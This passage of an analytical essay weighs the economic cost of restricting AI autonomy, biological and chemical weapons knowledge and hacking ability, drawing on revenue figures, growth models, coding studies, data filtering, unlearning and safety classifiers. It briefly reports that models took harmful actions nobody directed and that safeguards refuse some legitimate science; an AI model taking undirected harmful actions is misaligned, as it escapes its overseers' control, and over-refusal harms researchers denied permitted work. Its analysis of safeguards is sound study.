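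But the 2024 mix is a poor guide to OpenAI's revenue mix today. Subscriptions can include agents, and a company that starts with chat can later sell coding products or charge developers for access to its models. It can also sell advertising beside its answers. Advertising needs a large audience but not autonomous AI, though it gives the company a reason to influence what people buy. Without a recent breakdown, we can't tell whether most of OpenAI's revenue still comes from people asking a chatbot for help.

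### Who finishes the task

Anthropic's Economic Index measures use instead of revenue. It classifies millions of interactions with Claude by how the person and the model share the work. In the September 2025 edition, about 77 percent of the tasks that businesses sent through their own software were fully automated, compared with about half of tasks on the Claude.ai website, according to Windows Central's *A new Anthropic report shows where AI is spreading fastest*. On the website, the share of conversations in which people handed over a whole task with little discussion rose from 27 to 39 percent in eight months.

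The difference between the two groups comes partly from how they use Claude. A person using the website reads the answer and can ask for changes. When a company's software sends the request, often nobody is there to reply, so the task looks automated even if an employee checks the result an hour later.

The 77 percent also doesn't show how much business use needs autonomy, because software can automate a job like sorting the shop's reviews without taking many steps. And the index counts each task equally, whether it earns Anthropic a fraction of a cent or fifty dollars. If long tasks cost more, agents will have a larger share of revenue than of tasks. The September 2025 edition also predates Cowork and most of the revenue Anthropic has ever earned, so it is weak evidence of how people divide the work today.

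### What would remain after a limit

Even an exact split of revenue between chat and agents wouldn't show how much of the agent revenue could be recovered by selling substitutes. Claude Code's revenue figures, for example, don't separate customers who would accept a substitute from those who wouldn't. One programmer who lost an autonomous agent might go back to approving each change and keep paying most of the same bill. Another might have bought the agent to work overnight and have no use for one that stops every few minutes.

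They may even use it in the same way for much of the day. Claude Code can suggest the next line of a program, and it can also plan, write, test and correct a large piece of work. Some users watch every step and others look only at the result, but both pay the same price per token. Anthropic warns investors that its models have taken harmful actions that nobody directed (Mint, 2026), which is a sensible reason to keep watching.

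Spending is a rough measure of value for other reasons too. An agent that fails nine times before it succeeds costs more than one that succeeds immediately, but is no more useful. When Anthropic cut what customers paid for a task by about 40 percent with Claude Opus 5.5, its revenue from that work fell, even though the work was worth just as much to them.

Some of the revenue isn't legitimate value. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue from January to September 2026 came from customers who broke its rules, according to Mint. Mint says these customers probably include rival developers training their own models on Claude's answers. On nine-month revenue of $33.24 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

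The largest omission may be Anthropic's own use of Claude, which earns it nothing directly. Since April 2026, that use has been worth more each month, at the prices customers pay, than the company spends on staff, excluding payment in shares. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that it grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Much of this use is work on the next generation of models, so restricting AI research automation could be very costly to Anthropic without reducing its sales this year.

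Chat revenue and agent revenue are also connected. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), Anthropic describes individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people try Claude on their own and then persuade their employers to buy it. If those employers mainly want agents, a limit on autonomy would remove part of the reason for offering cheap chat. But a company that could sell only assistants would have more reason to make them good enough to charge for.

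### How much of the revenue needs autonomy?

Here, revenue depends on multi-step autonomy if the customer would stop paying once a person had to approve each step. No company publishes the share of its revenue that meets this definition, so the range that follows is an inference.

Agents account for an estimated 40 to 75 percent of Anthropic's revenue. The lower end matches the hypothetical company in which a quarter of users code. The upper end is somewhat above the result for the company in which half do, because ordinary coders probably spend more than people who don't code. Applying this estimate to customers who connect their own software is a guess, although their bills also grow with the number of steps.

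Perhaps 50 to 80 percent of that agent revenue depends on the agents' autonomy. A lower share would be surprising given how much customers pay for software that plans and tests its own work, but a share near 100 percent would imply that hardly any programmers would accept a supervised version. Multiplying the two low figures gives 20 percent, and the two high ones give 60 percent.

Between 20 and 60 percent of Anthropic's present revenue probably depends on multi-step autonomy. The share for the whole industry is likely lower, because chat subscriptions have made up more of other companies' revenue. If a second company with the same revenue earned only 10 percent of it from work that needs such autonomy, the combined range would be 15 to 35 percent. Limiting only open-ended agency would affect even less revenue, since it would still allow agents with a fixed task, such as repairing one program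 and then stopping.

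## How much of AI's projected value needs full automation?

A limit on autonomy that puts 20 to 60 percent of Anthropic's present revenue at risk could cost the wider economy a much larger or smaller share of the value AI might eventually add. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American output by less than 2 percent over ten years, while others have built models in which world output grows by more than 20 percent every year. Both start from the same description of work but differ on how much of it AI will take over and how much the remaining human work will slow everything else down.

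### Work as a bundle of tasks

In a task-based model, economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, collects receipts, matches them to bank payments, asks the client about unusual ones and signs the finished accounts. AI can help the bookkeeper do one of these tasks faster or take it over entirely. It can also create new tasks, such as checking the AI's output.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the gain with a short formula:

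Productivity gain = share of output in affected tasks × average cost saving

If a tenth of all spending goes on some task and AI cuts its cost by a fifth, the economy can make the same things with 2 percent fewer resources. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, he took the first input from two studies. One found that about 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, and he used the other to count only 23 percent of those, which leaves 4.6 percent. His result is a productivity gain of at most 0.66 percent over ten years. That implies an average saving of about 14 percent on the affected tasks, since 0.046 × 0.144 is roughly 0.0066. The gain in total output is somewhat larger, between 1.1 and 1.6 percent over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

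The studies behind these numbers date from 2023 and 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but uses new inputs, including results from businesses that had adopted generative AI. It also counts a whole job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

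Even if AI affected all of the exposed 20 percent and saved 40 percent of the cost, the formula would give a one-time gain of 8 percent. Anyone who projects much more must believe that AI will spread to far more tasks or do something other than make existing work cheaper. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. That is a fair criticism of his paper's scope, but it doesn't show that the missing channels are large.

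Most of the modest gain Acemoglu projects would probably remain if AI's autonomy were limited. The savings behind his estimate came from experiments in which people did their own work with an AI assistant, so they didn't depend on AI working unsupervised.

### The last hour of a ten-hour job

Suppose a bookkeeper works forty hours a week and needs ten hours for each set of accounts, which makes four sets a week. If AI eliminates five of the ten hours, the bookkeeper's output doubles to eight sets. If it eliminates nine, output rises tenfold to forty sets. By Amdahl's law, output can't rise further while each set still takes an hour of human time. If AI eliminates the last hour too, output depends instead on how many computers the firm can afford and how many customers it can find.

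The last tenth of the job therefore looks like the most valuable part. But if the firm's clients only want four sets of accounts a week, automating 90 percent of the work saves 36 hours, which is nine tenths of the 40 hours that full automation would save.

As with the cleaning robots, the value of full automation depends heavily on how much more people would buy. Most businesses need their accounts done once a year and wouldn't pay for a second set. But they might want a hundred times as much software or medical research, and in those fields, still needing a person would limit output and lose a lot of the value.

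### From one job to a whole economy

People can partly get around an economy's bottlenecks by buying more of what has become cheap and less of what hasn't. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can do this. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that buyers use when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 percent. At σ = 0, buyers need the inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for every frame and has no use for extra wheels. When σ is below 1, a large increase in one input relative to the other makes the other comparatively scarce and more expensive, and spending shifts towards whatever AI can't make cheaper. Economists call these Baumol effects.

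A simplified economy shows how much σ matters. Suppose that all tasks are equally important, that AI performs the automated ones in unlimited quantity, and that workers who lose a task move freely to the ones that remain. If people still do a share h of the tasks, and σ is below 1, total output can rise at most by a factor of

(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.606 |
|---|---|---|---|
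| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.5 times | 5.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 22 times | 345 times |

The first column repeats the bookkeeper's arithmetic. In the last column, people can substitute well enough that automating half the tasks makes the economy nearly six times as large. At σ = 1 or above, the gain has no ceiling.

### Twenty percent growth from 30 percent of tasks

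The value 0.606 comes from *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation by the research organisation Epoch AI, which sets the underlying parameter at −0.65. In the model, investors pay for chips and research that make AI more capable, so it takes over more tasks. This raises output, which gives investors more to spend on chips and research. As the economist Ben Golub noted in his review, this turns labour into something people can accumulate. A company might double its stock of chips in two years and run twice as many "digital workers" on them, while a country can't double its workforce that quickly.

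In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that under the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent, which they call explosive, requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The table suggests why so little automation can be enough. An economy that grew to 2.5 times its size over five years would average about 20 percent growth a year, although growth would then stop unless AI automated more tasks.

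The result depends on generous assumptions. The model assumes that every task can be automated with enough computing power and innovation, as Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges. It also assumes that displaced workers move to other tasks without friction and that investors spend whatever is worth spending. Potlogea and Ho don't believe the literal forecast, which had the economy growing 23 percent in 2027, and they added three optional settings that slow growth. The first assumes that AI developers capture only part of the value they create and so invest less. The second makes investors unsure how much automation is possible, and the third stops workers from changing tasks. (In the simplified economy, the third alone would lower the 30 percent ceiling from 2.5 to 1.7.) With all three on, growth is still 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks.

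Most economists who study AI expect far less than this, as Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out. Critics of GATE object that it doesn't explicitly model how slowly businesses adopt technology, or the robots that manual work would require. It also leaves out market power, which could let companies hold back output to keep prices up. Potlogea and Ho answer that other critics find the model too cautious, because it leaves out general productivity growth and rules out AI that rapidly improves its own software. But criticism from both sides doesn't show that the model is right, and its investment figures already look wrong. It put optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap. Investors may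 have missed an enormous opportunity, but it seems more likely that they saw obstacles the model omits.

Even if the 30 percent result is right, it only partly supports the case for restriction. It shows that an economy could grow very fast while people still did most kinds of work, but only if AI did its 30 percent of tasks entirely without people. If a rule put a person back into each of those tasks, human hours would limit them again.

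In the model, 30 percent automation is also a stage on the way to full automation, and investors know this. They invest so much early because AI could eventually do work for which employers now pay about $50 trillion a year. When Potlogea and Ho gave investors an even chance that automation would stop at 30 percent, and also limited how much of the value developers could capture, initial investment fell from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent. A permanent legal cap at 30 percent would presumably reduce investment further and eliminate much of the growth.

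### Where the extra code went

Programming is the best place to look for these bottlenecks, since agents have already taken over much of the coding. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that colleagues check before adding them to the product.

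By the tenth month, pull requests per active developer at the company had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave much smaller increases, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero, although He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with practice. The company also paid for AI without limits, so the researchers treat their figures as an upper bound for the industry.

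Total pull requests reached 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company relieved the bottleneck by automating part of the review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

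Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much growth a human-approval rule would have prevented. If the company had kept a person on 89 percent of pull requests, and reviewers had done the same amount of work as they actually did, volume could have grown to about 2.4 times the old level instead of 3.1. That is roughly two thirds of the actual increase. If the company had insisted on written comments at the old rate, volume would have reached only about 1.7 times the old level, a third of the actual increase. The growth lost to human oversight therefore depends a great deal on whether the reviewer has to do more than click "approve".

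The lost third or two thirds may not have been worth much, though. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that programmers later reversed, but they did not measure what the added code accomplished. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, come closer to measuring that. They tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that finish a task without oversight. With all three, developers recorded 180 percent more commits, which are saved sets of changes. But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out only 30 percent more releases, which are packaged versions that users can install. In four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but people didn't use new apps any more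 than before.

The unsupervised agents seem to have added almost nothing to software releases. Autocomplete raised releases by 10 percent and the supervised agents raised them by a further 20 percent, which compounds to 32 percent. Allowing for rounding, that accounts for the full 30 percent increase. On this evidence, without unsupervised coding agents the developers would have made somewhat fewer commits but released almost as much software.

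But someone who favours full automation can read the same figures as a measure of how much output human reviewers and release managers are holding back. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, well below GATE's 0.606. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, since one covers the stages of making software and the other covers tasks across a whole economy. Still, human work tightly limits output in the industry where AI has advanced furthest, which makes the early growth GATE projects harder to believe and the eventual removal of the last human more valuable. Demirer and colleagues can't say whether the unused apps were bad or customers hadn't found them. If customers hadn't found them, fully automating the programmers' work wouldn't help.

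### Can AI finish the job?

Full automation can be worth more than assistance only if AI can do the whole job. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether it can, using 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

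The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects when the index was launched in 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 15.8 percent. Newer models may well do better, but a client who relied on Fable 5 alone would have received unacceptable work about five times out of six. The testers let it spend up to $150 on each project, so even a success might not have saved the client much.

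The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge, which accepted 17.9 percent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted 6.25 percent. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see that the actual design was crude. Companies that replace human reviewers with automated ones might therefore accept work that a human would reject.

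The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client, and so excludes much ordinary employment. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that projects like these are so self-contained that a high score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole profession. Epoch's staff have since tested models on their own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that in October 2026 the two leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, which they call "still a failed task" because a person has to find and fix every mistake. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the following month's test included those two newer models and that again no model met the standard for employees.

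Hong and colleagues expect the economic effect to come in jumps, as models meet the full standard on one task after another and people hand those tasks over. Epoch had already dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. If Hong and colleagues are right, a rule that kept people in charge of a task would sacrifice little economic value until models became good enough at it, and then the loss would suddenly become large.

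### The case for helping people instead

Some economists think the enthusiasm for replacing people with machines is misplaced, even where machines could do the work. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that businesses, researchers and governments put too much effort into machines that imitate people and too little into machines that let people do new things. He asks readers to imagine that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but no modern medicine. People are richer today mostly because of work that nobody in ancient Greece did, so Daedalus could not have automated it.

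David Autor of MIT argues in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) that AI could let people with moderate training do work that now requires scarce experts, much as nurse practitioners already diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The benefit would go largely to those workers and their patients, so little of it would appear in an AI company's accounts. By contrast, an employer who replaces a worker saves the whole wage and knows exactly what the software is worth. This difference is a good reason to think markets undervalue augmentation. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, also found some signs of new work. AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours, though OpenAI has an interest in that finding and clients with large projects may be keener on AI.

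Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's task often augments somebody else. Navigation software automated the route-finding that London taxi drivers spend years learning, which let many people without that training drive for a living. A rule against automation would have blocked this software, but a rule against open-ended autonomy would have allowed it because it only finds routes and leaves the driving to a person.

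A more serious weakness of the Daedalus example is that his robots could do only the jobs that existed, while AI that could do everything people can do would also be able to invent medicines. Brynjolfsson's argument therefore works much better against machines that copy today's jobs than against the AI that Mechanize wants to build. For the next few years the weaker kind of AI is the relevant one, and if its gains are about as large as Acemoglu expects, most of them should survive a rule that keeps people directing the work. Such a rule would prevent most of the gains if the economy comes to resemble the GATE model, where growth comes from adding AI workers that nobody has to supervise.

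## Can biological and chemical weapons knowledge be kept out of a general model?

If developers can restrict any capability without losing much revenue, it should be the ability to help people make biological or chemical weapons. The knowledge comes mostly from a handful of scientific fields, and hardly any customer buys a chatbot for it. A rule against such help would affect very few of the jobs that AI might do, whereas a rule that keeps people in charge of AI's work would affect almost all of them, including bookkeeping and programming.

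### Leaving it out of the training text

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), reports the fullest public test of data filtering. They trained several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design, with 6.9 billion weights, and differed only in their training text. One was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text from which a filter had removed documents about hazardous biology.

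The filter first flagged any document that contained at least two keywords from a list, which covered 8 to 9 percent of the text. The strictest version deleted every flagged document. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept those classified as harmless, which cut deletions in that phase from 9.4 to 5 percent.

The researchers then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss on unrelated subjects such as law, history and everyday common sense. The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. That share should be even lower for larger models, because the computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the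 computing needed for training also rises with the size of the model.

But "no loss" refers only to unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues also tested school and college biology, but they left out virology and medical genetics because both overlap too much with the hazardous material. The results therefore give little idea of what a virologist would lose. It may be a lot, because the filter was crude. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The keyword list alone presumably flagged an even larger share of harmless documents, since O'Brien and colleagues added the classifier to reduce false alarms.

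More precise filters already exist. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that an article on another subject lost only the passage they wanted to filter out. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, deleting tokens preserved more knowledge of biology than deleting documents.

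The effect on medicine also grew with model size. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. It showed no noticeable drop on tests of biology or other sciences, but its answers to common health questions were about ten times less correct, and no company could sell that as a general assistant. Filtering preserves most of a model's commercial value only if the developer can define a forbidden subject much narrower than medicine.

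Shilov and colleagues instead confined biology knowledge to a dedicated part of a small model during training, then deleted that part. This preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than a strict filter did, but the model needed about 6 percent more computing to learn everything else. For a training run that spent $500 million on computing, the extra cost would be about $30 million, compared with roughly $4 million for a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

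Developers can also make the missing knowledge harder to relearn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge while training a model on filtered text. Restoring that knowledge took more than twenty times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression somewhat reduced the model's performance on other subjects, although the trade-off improved as models got larger.

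### A genome model with a deliberate gap

Developers of specialised biological models already leave some data out of training. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The exclusion doesn't cover viruses that infect only bacteria. The model is still useful for studying the genomes of people, crops and microbes, and someone who works on those may never notice the gap.

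Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested a similar exclusion by training protein models of several sizes, with and without viral proteins, and comparing how well they predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved 99 percent as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins but only 36 percent as much on viral proteins. A company that designs industrial enzymes would therefore lose almost nothing by using a filtered model.

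The losses among viruses were less well targeted, mostly affecting predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, rather than the pathogens that most concerned the researchers. A broad filter could therefore make a model much less useful for HIV research without making it much safer. Once a developer has published the weights, other people can also partly restore the missing knowledge, so excluding the data can't be the only safeguard.

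### Removing it afterwards

A developer who has already trained a model can try unlearning. In a typical method, the developer collects hazardous examples for the model to forget and ordinary examples for it to keep. Further training then scrambles the model's internal activity on the hazardous examples while keeping it the same on the ordinary ones.

The model also loses useful knowledge because facts about a disease and facts about its vaccine draw on the same understanding of cells and immune systems. The adjustment disrupts whatever the hazardous examples rely on, and only the examples in the second group limit the disruption. The model may lose a harmless topic that closely resembles the hazardous examples if the developer forgot to include it in the second group.

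O'Brien and colleagues found that their unlearning method had about as little effect on general benchmark scores as filtering did. But when they gave the models a scientific passage that contained the answer to a question, the filtered models could answer it, while the models that had undergone unlearning did badly. Although this failure is an advantage if the user is dangerous, it makes the model much less useful to a virologist who wants help with scientific papers.

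### Screening requests

Anthropic trains its safeguard classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which the company calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports a test of an early version on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. Few customers would have noticed the extra refusals, but almost a quarter more computing is a serious expense for a company that sells its model by the token.

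The successor needs only 3.5 percent of the computing that the previous system used, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). If the previous system added 23.7 percent to the cost of running Claude, the new one adds about 0.8 percent. A simple probe reads the internal activity Claude already produces while answering, and sends only about 5.5 percent of traffic on to a full classifier. In a month-long run on customers' queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05 percent of them.

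The fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent overstates the improvement in accuracy, because the older design refused only 0.073 percent of queries when Cunningham and colleagues measured it themselves. Some of the queries in the 0.05 percent presumably deserved to be refused, so the rate of false refusals is below 0.05 percent.

The average refusal rate across all customers can hide a much higher rate for a few. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. If life scientists sent 1 percent of all queries and received all the refusals, Claude would refuse 5 percent of their queries. The rate would presumably be higher for someone who works on pathogens all day.

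### Selling a model that crosses the threshold

Anthropic uses two thresholds to decide how much protection a model needs. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons. According to MCNAIR's outside review of the evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-2 when a well-resourced team could use it in place of extremely specialised expertise.

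Anthropic (2026) summarises its system cards, which report its models' abilities and safety tests. The company treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but judges that it doesn't reach the higher CB-2 threshold. Crossing the lower threshold meant that Anthropic had to add safeguards, including some screening, but it could still put the model on general sale.

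The safeguards on Opus 5.5 are broader than those on its predecessor, Opus 5, and also limit biology research that could do good as well as harm. Anthropic kept the narrower safeguards for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, two cheaper models that it also treats as CB-1 but considers well below Opus 5.5 in the skills needed to develop new weapons. A biologist whom Opus 5.5 turns away may therefore get an answer from Sonnet 5.5, although probably a less expert one. This suggests that safeguards will block more legitimate work as models approach CB-2, because the skills needed to invent a new weapon are largely those of a good research biologist and are harder to restrict separately than instructions for making known weapons.

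A developer might avoid some of this by not training the dangerous skills. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes the model's relative weakness at hacking and biological threats partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training. Anthropic still pitched it as equal to or better than Fable 5 on many practical tasks, at half the price. If thezvi is right, Anthropic left out dangerous skills and still had a strong general product to sell. But it treated Opus 5 as CB-1 too, so the model still needed classifiers.

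The thresholds are only as reliable as the tests used to apply them. MCNAIR points out that they depend on tests that require a lot of human work, which are hard to repeat for every new model. Anthropic used only automated tests of these abilities for Haiku 5.5 because it did not consider the model one of the most advanced.

Rival developers could share some of the work. The first *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) says competitors may find it in their own interest to share some things, including carefully defined risk thresholds, because no company or country benefits when AI enables an attack. By the same reasoning, developers could share filters for training text. A company would give up little by helping its rivals remove weapons knowledge, since almost nobody chooses a model for that knowledge.

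### Who loses, and how to let them back in

Restrictions most affect people whose ordinary work resembles weapons research. Vaccine developers need to know how a pathogen infects people and evades the immune system. Toxicologists study how poisons act so that doctors can treat them and regulators can set safe limits. Researchers who track outbreaks need to know which changes could make a pathogen more dangerous. Strictly filtering the training data would make the model less useful to all of them, and a strict classifier would block more of their requests.

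The obvious remedy is vetted access, where the provider checks who a customer is, where they work and what they need, then gives approved customers a fuller version of the model.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper alternative to training a separate model for each group of customers. The method adds small modules to a model and trains it so that each module absorbs most of what the model learns about one sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. A provider could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. One training run could produce five versions of the model at a fifth of the cost of training five models on separately filtered data. With its modules removed, the model performed much like one trained without the sensitive text. The largest model tested had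 5 billion weights, so developers would still have to show that the method works in a leading commercial system.

Other designs store the knowledge outside the model or restrict access to it within the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive literature for trusted users only. This relies on filtered models still being able to work with text they are given. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes leaving the knowledge in the model and training it to refuse unless the provider's own software has added a special marker. That spares the provider from maintaining several models, but the model still contains the dangerous knowledge if the restriction fails.

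Under all of these designs, the provider still has to decide whom to trust. A large drug company has lawyers and safety officers who can fill in the application forms. A graduate student, or a small laboratory in a country where the provider has no staff, may wait months or never get approval. Checking credentials also won't stop a qualified researcher with bad intentions, so providers would need to monitor the people they approve.

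### How much revenue is at stake?

No published figure seems to exist for what these researchers spend on AI. The best available proxy is the share of queries that Anthropic's classifiers flag, which is 0.05 percent. If flagged queries earn as much as any others, they account for about $17 million of Anthropic's nine-month revenue of $33.24 billion.

The 0.05 percent estimate is too low if customers who are refused take the rest of their work elsewhere. If they send nineteen acceptable queries for every one that Claude refuses, and all of these customers leave, the loss is 1 percent of revenue, or about $330 million. A reasonable estimate is that between 0.05 and 1 percent of AI revenue depends on the restricted knowledge.

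The estimate assumes that the rest of the industry resembles Anthropic, and it uses a flag rate from before Anthropic introduced the broader safeguards on Opus 5.5. Those safeguards could push the share above 1 percent. If s is 1 percent, substitutes recover none of the lost value, and extra computing and false refusals together remove another 1 percent, then retained value is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent. Even if s were 5 percent, about 94 percent would remain.

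The loss to society could be much larger than the commercial loss. A vaccine laboratory may spend less on AI than a mid-sized software company, yet delaying its work by a few months during a pandemic could lead to many deaths. The restriction might also prevent a pandemic, so the risk of delay is a better argument for vetting users carefully than for dropping the restriction. But a developer that refused everyone access to this knowledge would lose at most about 1% of its sales, so it has little commercial reason to pay for good vetting.

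## Can dangerous hacking ability be separated from ordinary programming?

Much of what makes an AI model good at programming also makes it good at hacking, and programmers are among the industry's best customers. Hardly anybody buys a model for its knowledge of viruses, so an AI company can filter virology out of the training text and lose only a few laboratories as customers. Filtering out what a hacker needs to know would mean removing explanations of how programs use memory, how websites check passwords and how computers on a network authenticate each other, which would make the model bad at programming.

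### The same skill until the last step

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Suppose a programmer at a bank asks a model to check the login page for vulnerabilities. The model has to read the code, find the assumptions built into it about the people logging in, and think of a case that breaks one of them. A thief who had a copy of the code would ask for the same analysis, but would then write an exploit, while the programmer would repair the page. The programmer might also want a working exploit, to show a doubtful manager that the flaw is real and to test the repair. If the exploit stops working after the repair, that is good evidence that the repair succeeded.

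In its account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic accepts that all security capabilities are dual use. OpenAI's models have improved at programming and hacking together. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* reports that the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex got better at large programming projects and much better at cybersecurity. In August 2026, the company found the same combination in a model called Astra, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

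Some hacking ability, though, comes from specialised training that a developer can leave out, as Anthropic may have done with Claude Opus 5. OpenAI trained one of its coding models, GPT-5.3-Codex, to find vulnerabilities, SecurityBrief Asia reported. In November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it says beats the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse them, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. But OpenAI had already put Astra in its highest danger category for hacking, so leaving out the specialised training would probably slow the growth of hacking ability but not stop it.

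### Holding back a model

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic tried several ways of selling models that could hack, restricting different things at different times. The year was therefore a natural experiment in how restrictions affect sales, but a very rough one, because neither company seems to have published figures that isolate the effect.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal system for rating dangerous capabilities, has a "High" level for models that could make real cyberattacks significantly easier. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model the company treated as High for hacking. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out. It still sold the model but withheld full access through its API, which lets customers' own software use a model, because that access would have made it easy to automate attacks on a large scale, according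 to Machine Herald (2026). Security professionals who needed fewer restrictions could apply to a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it was adjusting the restrictions.

Anthropic went much further in April by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general sale. It gave the model only to selected defenders and companies that maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. SecurityBuzz's *Frontier AI Just Got a Kill Switch for Hackers* reports that about 50 organisations had access at first and that Anthropic later added another 150. Anthropic gave up whatever ordinary customers would have paid for the model's skills other than hacking.

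This gave defenders a head start. Glasswing uncovered more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, of which 1,094 had confirmed severity ratings, according to a count by The Hacker News that Winsome Marketing cites. If those figures are right, finding flaws had become much faster than checking them.

Anthropic's lead was brief, however. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, soon gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a series of expert-level hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The difference is too small to show which model was better. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 for general use, with safeguards, so Anthropic was losing sales by withholding an ability that a rival already had in a commercial product.

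### One model under two names

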